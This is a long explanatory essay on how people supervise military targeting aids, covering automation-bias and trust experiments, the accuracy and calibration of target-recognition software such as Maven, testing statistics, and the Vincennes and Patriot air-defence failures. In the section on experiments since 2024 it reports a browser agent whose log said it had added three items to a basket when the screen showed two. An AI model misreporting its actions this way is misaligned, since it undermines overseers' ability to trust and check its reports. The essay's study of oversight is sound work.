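People are more likely to overlook what they are searching for if it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Per 1,000 images, that is 35 misses out of 500 tools compared with 3 out of 10, so making the tools 50 times rarer reduced the number of misses only about twelvefold.

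Part of the explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. They also come to demand more evidence before they report a find, and signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer sums up all the signs that a recommended target is wrong as a single score. Sound targets score 0 on average and wrong ones score *d*, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects every target that scores above a cut-off. If a share *p* of the recommendations is wrong, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes in total is:

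cut-off = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)/p]

The second term grows as errors become rarer. The table shows the result for *d* = 2.5, an invented value that describes a fairly skilled reviewer.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Best cut-off | Wrong targets missed | Sound targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 2% | 2.81 | 62% | 0.25% |
| 0.2% | 3.74 | 89% | 0.01% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling sound targets from wrong ones in every row and always makes as few mistakes as possible, yet the share of wrong targets that get through rises from 11% to 89%. This can happen without laziness or gullibility, because a reviewer who has learned that nearly all the recommendations are sound will reasonably attribute most odd-looking files to chance.

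The calculation gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake, which few people would accept if the wrong target were a school. If approving a wrong target is 49 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best cut-off at an error rate of 2% falls back to 1.25. In 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer then approves about 2 of the 20 wrong targets instead of 12, but also rejects about 103 sound targets instead of 2.

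The 2005 experiment involved no automated aid, and targeting officers do more than screen images. Still, the effect should apply to any supervisor who looks for occasional mistakes in a long series of good recommendations. Besides Bainbridge's argument, it is another reason to expect supervisors to miss a larger share of errors as software improves.

### Telling friend from enemy

Some experiments have tested aids that help a soldier decide whether to shoot. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition at targets representing friends and enemies. Their rifles carried an identification system that worked either 100% or 60% of the time, and they wore goggles that reduced their vision by different amounts. Lower system reliability strongly increased the number of friendly targets the soldiers shot,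 by an amount that depended on how well they could see. Neither the goggles nor the system's reliability significantly changed how many enemy targets they missed.

Many identification systems can confirm a friend but not an enemy. They send out a signal, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder is broken. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied how people respond to an "unknown" result in a simulated battle. Participants' readiness to shoot matched the system's actual reliability better when they were told how reliable it was than when they had to work that out themselves. Their reliance on the system correlated with how much they said they trusted it, but not with how reliable they believed it to be.

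This result supports telling supervisors their software's error rate. However, a force that estimates this rate from past strikes will underestimate it if some wrong strikes go undiscovered.

### Distrust of good advice

People can also rely on an aid too little. In three experiments reported in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002), almost 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain and could rely on their own judgment or on an aid. They tended to favour their own judgment. They said they thought more highly of automated aids than of human ones, but in practice they were more likely to disregard the automated ones.

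A follow-up by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, suggests how this distrust arises. Students at first expected the aid to be good. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation restored trust even when the trust was unwarranted. A briefing on a system's weaknesses could therefore make supervisors less careful, because knowing why a machine fails makes it seem easier to understand.

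Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, studied how people use advice in an X-ray screening task. Participants received advice simultaneously from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they often disregarded both.

These results are compatible with the evidence of automation bias because the situations differ. In the detection task, students could form their own opinion from the photograph, and they had seen the aid fail on pictures that they found easy. In the flight simulators, participants were busy, and the aid gave them a reason to stop looking at a dial. The same officer could plausibly dismiss an obviously wrong label on a clear image, then accept a label on a blurred one ten minutes later without checking. Distrust can also harm civilians, because an officer who has learned to ignore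 warnings about civilian buildings will ignore the correct ones too.

### Experiments since 2024

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, to study who relies on AI advice too much and who relies on it too little. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the aid's competence also affected the answers.

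If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could do more harm than no course by moving people from mild suspicion to overconfidence. The evidence is indirect, since the survey compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not train anyone. Experience with one system can also shape trust in the next. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable driving aid carried that trust over to other aids, which might be less capable. A unit that replaces one targeting program with another could likewise trust the new one too much.

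*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants had to tell enemies from civilians in images they saw only briefly, and then decide whether to kill them in a simulated drone strike. After their first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell substantially. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and making it look more human increased trust only modestly.

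These participants saw the images only for a moment, so they had little evidence to check the advice against, and they did not know that the advice was random. People who are unsure of their first answer and assume the robot is better at the task have good reason to switch. The experiment shows how much people defer to an untested machine when they have little else to go on. It is weaker evidence about supervisors who have a file of evidence and fail to read it, as the students with reliable instruments did. A supervisor with a few seconds and a poor image is closer to Holbrook's participants, and the outcome then depends almost entirely on the quality of the software.

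Experiments with newer AI agents, which carry out computer tasks in many steps, can give supervisors far more evidence to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. They could read its plan, actions and explanations, look at screenshots, and take over. Among completed attempts, person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong and 10 of 12 comparisons between the price of aquarium passes and that of daily tickets. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed this, although the basket on the screen contained only two.

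The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task in a "reasonable" way. This is worrying for targeting software that presents a tidy chain of evidence with each recommendation, since a sensible procedure can start from a false record. However, each study had only 12 people, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain, and the worst consequence of a mistake was a wrong order.

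Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. One explanation is that a person who is better at the task can also tell which advice to reject. As software overtakes analysts at recognising vehicles, analysts' corrections to its identifications may increasingly make them worse, even though analysts may still have knowledge of a building or a neighbourhood that the software lacks.

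*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the supervisor's job into three goals of increasing difficulty: taking over when the machine fails, detecting its individual errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The shutdown at the end of the flight-simulator experiment tested the first goal, most of the other experiments tested the second, and Vaccaro's review measured the third. A supervisor of targeting software mainly needs to be good at the second. According to Gaube and colleagues, this depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the supervisor can spot them, and whether the available interventions work. They write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood".

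### Trained crews under threat

Laboratory studies could overstate or understate how often military crews miss errors. Students are novices, and trained crews may well catch errors that students miss. But experienced users have also had more time to get used to a system that works. The flight-simulator effect appeared after 20 minutes, and no laboratory study keeps people at a screen for months of night shifts.

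Fear and fatigue are equally hard to reproduce in experiments. Kahn and colleagues conclude that time limits, difficult tasks, workload and stress can increase or reduce automation bias. A crew that believes a missile is about to hit it may accept a false alarm because hesitation could be fatal, or may concentrate harder than a student in a flight simulator would. Researchers cannot ethically put people in real danger, so the closest substitute is to study investigations of real shootdowns, such as those that Patriot crews carried out in 2003. Experiments on volunteers working alone also leave out the rules, ranks and habits of military organisations. An officer who notices a mistake may still not object to a target that a general wants to hit.

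Experiments that compare serving personnel with civilians are useful only if the groups are otherwise similar. *Leading the Convoy* asked 29 members of US special operations forces and 126 undergraduates to choose a convoy route when a human adviser and an automated one disagreed. The soldiers' average age was 38 and the students' was 19, so any difference between the groups could come from age as easily as from military experience. The live-fire test with military police used real weapons, but its targets could not shoot back.

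Participants in experiments often also have the advantage of knowing or suspecting that the aid will fail. The flight-simulator participants were explicitly warned, and the pointer moved back to the centre as soon as they caught a fault. A targeting officer who approves the wrong building may never learn of the mistake and so cannot adjust. The aids in these experiments also fail much more often than any force would accept. The 1992 report counted a routine that misses 12.5% of faults as highly reliable, and people catch frequent errors more easily than rare ones. For both reasons, supervisors in war could do worse than the participants did.

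Researchers use aids with high error rates to keep experiments short. To tell a group of supervisors who miss 10% of errors from a group who miss 20%, an experiment needs about 200 errors per group. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, each group has to review 10,000 recommendations, which would take 200 hours at 72 seconds each. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but a group of 20 officers could do it in ten hours each during an exercise.

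## Tests of target-recognition software

Militaries have published few measurements of how accurately target-recognition software identifies targets, and the best-known ones date from 2024 or earlier. They suggest that accuracy can fall by half or more when the terrain, weather or camera angle changes, sometimes while the software's stated confidence stays high.

### From image to score

A digital image is a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each point. A recognition model puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers usually detect edges and patches of colour, and later ones detect combinations of these, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. Developers train the model on images that people have labelled. After each batch, a program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Training a single algorithm for Maven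 might take 10,000 images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the programme.

The last layer gives a raw score for each kind of object the model knows. A common formula, called softmax, turns the raw scores *z* into percentages:

score for object i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(z) over all the objects)

For example, the truck under the trees might get raw scores of 4 for "rocket launcher", 1.5 for "farm truck" and 0.5 for "bus". The formula turns these into 90%, 7% and 3%, and the software draws a box around the truck and labels it a rocket launcher. Maven's map outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other protected places in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

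The formula does not guarantee that a label given 90% has a 90% chance of being right. The percentages must add up to 100% across the model's categories. If the truck is really a drilling rig, and the model has no category for drilling rigs, the formula still divides the whole 100% among launcher, farm truck and bus. The formula also uses only the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of −2, −4.5 and −5.5 could mean that the image matches no category well, yet they also produce 90% for "rocket launcher".

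A model may also learn the wrong clues. If most of the launchers in the training images stood on sand and most of the farm trucks on grass, the model may have partly learned to tell sand from grass. It would do well on test images from the same collection, but confidently label a farm truck in a desert as a launcher. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which people use it. According to a 2026 paper by ARI, a US advocacy group, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well over Russia or Germany.

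A model's target labels can be less reliable in the field than in a test if targets are rarer there, even if every object looks the same as in training. For example, a model might recognise 95% of launchers and mistake 1% of trucks for launchers. In a test with equal numbers of launchers and trucks, 99% of its "launcher" labels would be right. On roads with 1,000 trucks for every launcher, it would wrongly label about ten trucks for each launcher it found, so only about 9% of its "launcher" labels would be right.

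### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, testers group the system's labels by stated confidence and count the correct ones in each group. The table shows the results for a hypothetical model that labels 1,000 objects in conditions like those it was trained in and 1,000 more in new conditions.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct in familiar conditions | Correct in new conditions |
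|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 51 (51%) | 30 (30%) |
| 70% | 200 | 138 (69%) | 80 (40%) |
| 90% | 700 | 630 (90%) | 350 (50%) |
| Average 82% | 1,000 | 819 (82%) | 460 (46%) |

In familiar conditions the model is well calibrated, since its stated and actual accuracy never differ by more than one percentage point. In new conditions the average gap is 36 points, and it is widest where the model is most confident. A commander who tells staff to consider only labels with 90% confidence would get 700 labels in both conditions. In familiar conditions 70 of them would be wrong, and in new conditions 350 would be wrong, with no sign on the screen of the higher error rate.

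A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that is right only 25% of the time is well calibrated if its confidence scores are 25%, and supervisors would then know to ignore it or check everything. A poor model with low scores may be safer to supervise than a better one that gives high scores to its mistakes.

### The Air Force trial

The best-known military example of poor calibration is an experimental US Air Force targeting program, which Defense One described in 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was accurate "maybe about 25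 percent of the time".

Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence, which he put at 90%. A supervisor who believed this figure would expect 10 wrong labels in every 100 but get about 75. Simpson blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the result doesn't show how much each of them mattered. Simpson also didn't give the number of images, so 25% is only a rough figure. Some later accounts claim more for the test than Simpson did. A March 2026 article in Air Force Times says the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One described a test of an experimental program.

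The obvious remedy is to train the software on images from more angles, but militaries often don't have them. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former navy pilot cited by Defense One, explains that a military may have a great deal of overhead footage but very little from other viewpoints. Car makers can photograph as many pedestrians as they like, but militaries have fewer chances to photograph Chinese and Russian missile launchers. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. These can add new angles but may also repeat errors and omissions in the originals.

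### The Maven figures

Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from small reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the figure from Defense One.

The figures now quoted most often come from Manson's February 2024 article for Bloomberg. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, partly because its training data came mostly from deserts. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported that later in 2024 the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C" and said officials would welcome any system that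 did better.

The images and objects probably differed between 2017 and 2024, so the results don't show that Maven got worse. The published summaries also don't make clear what kind of mistake makes up the missing 40%, so nobody outside the programme can use the 60% figure to estimate the number of wrong strikes. If Maven overlooked 40 of every 100 tanks, the main consequence would be missed targets. If it mislabelled 40 of every 100 objects, as many as 400 of its recommendations in every 1,000 might be wrong, and supervisors who caught 90% of these would still let 40 through.

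Manson's book reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a success rate of only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The people in the Philippines presumably did not look very different from people elsewhere, which suggests that the models had relied heavily on the background. The book also reports that in Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

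### What has appeared since 2024

No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public. The 2024 figures are probably out of date, because image models have improved a great deal and Maven's developers have collected more data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has run much of the programme, claims on its undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* to have improved its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures. The models may have overtaken analysts in general since 2024, or only on certain objects in good images. Which of these is true matters for supervision, because analysts who are less accurate than the software tend to make its results worse.

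Other recent reports are less favourable. In a March 2026 interview with Jon Bateman, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones covered in the book. Developers had adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships from drones and trained them on a large collection of images from the region. In demonstrations in 2025, the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Some of the trouble was that the algorithms arrived late and were hard to install on different companies' drones. Shabibi reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) that there is no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate.

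Officials have told Manson that they would accept more mistakes at sea than in a city. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, nearly every ship left there may be hostile, the reverse of the situation with the launcher on a crowded road. Where 95% of ships are enemy ships, software that labels every ship as hostile is right 95% of the time, even if it cannot tell one ship from another. That software would be useless near a busy port and dangerous to friendly ships in the area. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use without a description of where the test took place.

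### Weather, camouflage and decoys

Bad weather hides details that a model needs and adds others that were not in its training data. In *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022), researchers added falling snow to test images for a drone that looks for people. The accuracy of a simple model fell from 73% to 58%. The accuracy of a more advanced model fell only from 94% to 90%, but this meant that its error rate almost doubled, from 5.7% to 10.3%. The snow was artificial, so the test left out effects such as a wet lens. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that spray on the cameras of small drone boats sometimes made the algorithm lose track of a ship.

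Camouflage mainly causes the software to miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no test data, and the figure describes one company's experience at the front. The figure is still useful because the company sells such drones and has little reason to play down their abilities. Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works better in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

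Decoys cause the opposite mistake. An inflatable tank is meant to look like a tank, so a model that labels it as one with 95% confidence has done what its developers trained it to do. More training on photographs of real tanks may not help. A supervisor looking at the same photograph may also be fooled, but a heat or radar image could show that the tank has no engine or is made of rubber. An enemy can also cause a model to make mistakes that a person wouldn't. ARI cites an experiment in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made a model confidently classify it as a speed-limit sign.

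Target-recognition software can mistake civilian objects for military targets. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), a program that searched satellite images for excavators often mistook ground graders, another kind of construction vehicle, for them. The researchers retrained the model with graders as a separate category. Accuracy rose from 89% to 95%, and the share of its "excavator" labels that were correct rose from 81% to 91%. They could easily fix the error because they had examined the mistakes and recognised the graders. If software in a war zone mistook a crane for a launcher, someone would first have to find out what had actually been destroyed.

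### Software that abstains

Software could avoid some errors by passing images it detects as unfamiliar to a person instead of labeling them. The simplest method is to withhold a label whenever the score is below a threshold. With a 90% threshold, the invented model in the calibration table would reduce its share of wrong labels from 18% to 10% in familiar conditions. In new conditions, the share would fall only from 54% to 50%, because so many of the model's wrong labels have high scores.

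Developers can also train several models and have the software abstain when they disagree. This works when the models classify an odd image differently, but it fails when they were all trained on the same images and rely on the same misleading feature, such as sand. That is another example of shared-cause failure.

A third method measures how far the new image is from the training images, using the model's internal description of each image rather than the score. A drilling rig may be far enough from all the training images to trigger a warning, but a good decoy or a civilian vehicle that resembles a launcher will not, because its image is close to those of real targets. Developers can add a category for "none of these", as the satellite researchers did for false detections, but the model learns it only from the examples they thought to include.

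*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible labels instead of one. Developers use labelled images held out of training to decide how large the sets must be to include the right label, say, 95% of the time. If the set for a truck contains both "rocket launcher" and "farm truck", the software refers the image to an analyst. The 95% rate is mathematically guaranteed, but only as an average over many images. The guarantee also holds only if the new images come from conditions like those in the developers' images, so it is lost if a model is moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

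Abstaining also takes analysts' time. If the software refers 300 of every 1,000 objects to them and a proper check takes ten minutes, those checks require 50 hours of work. A commander in a hurry may lower the confidence threshold so that the software refers fewer objects, and supervisors may grow complacent about the labels it does assign. None of these methods would detect an out-of-date file on a building.

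A force could instead forbid the use of a model in conditions where it is known to fail. However, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that users may not know what mistakes a large model could make or why, because nobody can fully trace how it gets from an image to a label. They can forbid its use in snow, for example, only after someone has seen it fail there.

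### How many trials a test needs

Measuring ordinary accuracy takes fairly few test images. If a model is right about 60% of the time, 1,000 independent images are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about three percentage points. It takes far more test cases to show that a serious error is rare, such as an ambulance labelled as a troop carrier or a wrong target that neither the software nor the supervisor detects.

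If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 30 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. After 300 they can say that it is below 1%, and to show that it is below 1 in 1,000 they need about 3,000. If failures occur during the test, they need more:

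| Failures during the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, 13 of the 13,000 targets reportedly struck in the first month of the Iran war would have been wrong.

The trials must also be independent, which rules out most easy ways of reaching 3,000. At 30 frames a second, a video of one tank produces 3,000 images in 100 seconds, but they show the same tank in the same light. Photographs from a single flight have a similar problem. If testers took 100 images on each of 30 flights and the results within a flight had a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 images would be equivalent to only about 144 independent ones. A test with no failures would then show a failure rate below about 2%, not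 0.1%.

A test with no failures also provides no evidence about conditions that the testers left out. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three camera angles make 60 combinations. If 3,000 trials are divided evenly among them, each combination gets only 50, so the failure rate in any one of them could still be as high as 6%. Testing each combination to the 1 in 1,000 standard would take 180,000 trials.

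Testers need a way to guess where a model is likely to fail. With older software, engineers could go through the written rules and ask what would happen if each part failed, but a trained model has no such rules. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether a second AI model that can describe images in words can find what a classifier's mistakes have in common, such as a particular background. The researchers first tried the method on photographs of dog breeds. They then tried it on military vehicles, because military images are usually of lower quality and cover fewer environments. The method can speed up the search for patterns, but it can find them only in images that someone has collected and labelled.

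Software updates require further testing. Manson told Bateman that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff gathered new satellite images and had Maven's algorithms retrained overnight. This was a sensible response to distribution shift, but 3,000 error-free trials of the old model do not prove that the retrained one is safe, since retraining can create new errors while it fixes old ones. Wood and Rebera warn that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it.

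### Who checks the tests

The US armed services largely run their own weapons tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said a review had found some of the office's work redundant.

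A service can still run 3,000 trials after the cut, but fewer people outside the service will be left to ask whether the trials were independent, whether they included snow and decoys, and who decided what counted as a failure. Answering these questions takes more work for a model that changes every few weeks than for a missile that stays the same for years. A flaw in Maven can also now affect more users. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. An analyst may therefore no longer have another system to check Maven's answer against.

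## Investigations of air-defence shootdowns

Air defence offers the longest record of crews supervising machines that classify targets in combat. The US Army first fielded its Patriot missile system in 1984, and the US Navy's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles from warships, saw some of its first fighting in 1988. In both systems, computers track and sort radar contacts much faster than people could, while a crew approves or vetoes the shots. If the crew destroys an airliner or a friendly jet, people soon notice the loss, and a formal inquiry usually follows.

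### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the radar measured, what each console could display and which buttons the operators pressed.

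| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily until the missiles hit at 13,500 feet | Descending by 1,000 feet per mile |
| Identification signal | Mode III, the civilian signal | Mode II, with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3 or 4 miles off its centre line | Out of the airway and moving into an attack position |

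The first error was misidentifying the airliner. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries. A few minutes after the airliner took off, an operator on the Vincennes queried the contact and got a Mode II reply. The operator had set the device to receive signals from the area around the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The signal never appeared again, but from then on nearly everyone in the control room treated the contact as an F-14. Only one officer suggested that it might be an airliner.

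According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor did not find it, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. Nine radio warnings, five of them on a military frequency, went unanswered.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The reports to the captain, Will Rogers, were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began reporting that it was descending, although his console showed a steady climb. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the same figures on his console but passed the reports on without looking at them. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was following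 the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude. He turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

A navy medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously reject data that contradict it. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes two other possibilities. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who typed in the old number would then have seen accurate figures for the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Or the crew may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude. The inquiry never fully reconciled the testimony with the tapes.

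Senior officers disagreed about whether the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report was decisive. Orders in force at the time labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew would have presumed the airliner hostile even without the F-14 report. But Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft, even though he had permission to shoot and his adviser urged him to. He might well have waited longer if he had known that the aircraft was climbing.

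The crew's mistaken beliefs also shaped the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe at first said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the normal air corridor. The inquiry corrected all three points. Without the ship's tapes, investigators would have had less to set against the testimony of several sailors who sincerely but wrongly remembered a descent.

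Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly throughout, so a more accurate radar would not have helped. The crew needed a display that made the climb obvious and someone to check it. Crowe recommended that the large display show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and the Pentagon also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators. No one faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

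### The Patriot clock at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never tracked the Scud and did not fire. The battery's computer was wrong, and the crew had little chance to notice. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the computer calculated time.

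When a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next from its speed and the time since the radar last detected it. The computer then processes radar returns only from that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A computer cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary, just as nobody can write one-third exactly as a decimal. It begins 0.000110011 and goes on forever. The Patriot's 24-bit registers cut it off, as Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*:

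stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

error per tenth of a second = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths, which gives:

total error = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
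| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a speed of 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres, still enough to make the computer search the wrong part of the sky.

This error alone should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same third of a second, subtracting one from the other removes the error. Skeel found that the error did not cancel because of an incomplete software update. When programmers adapted the old software for fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error in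 the result.

The army knew about the fault two weeks before the attack. On 11 February the office in charge of the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses its target at a shift of 50%, which it would reach after 20 hours at that rate, but officials did not calculate this. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how many hours were too many, because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

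Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The crew had no obvious reason to restart it, because the computer discarded radar returns from outside the area it had calculated. The army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, but during the war it ran in one place for days. American commanders had also decided against attaching portable data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis used theirs, which is how the fault was discovered.

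Skeel adds that experts seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but with a correct clock it might have fired and missed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. The fullest account of how this happened is John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied the system since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

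Engineers had taken the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A Patriot monitors much more crowded and ambiguous airspace, so the army at first told crews not to use the mode. But the Scuds of 1991 were too fast for people to approve each step, and crews switched to automatic. After that war, the army came to trust the mode while cutting its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper and "got nowhere".

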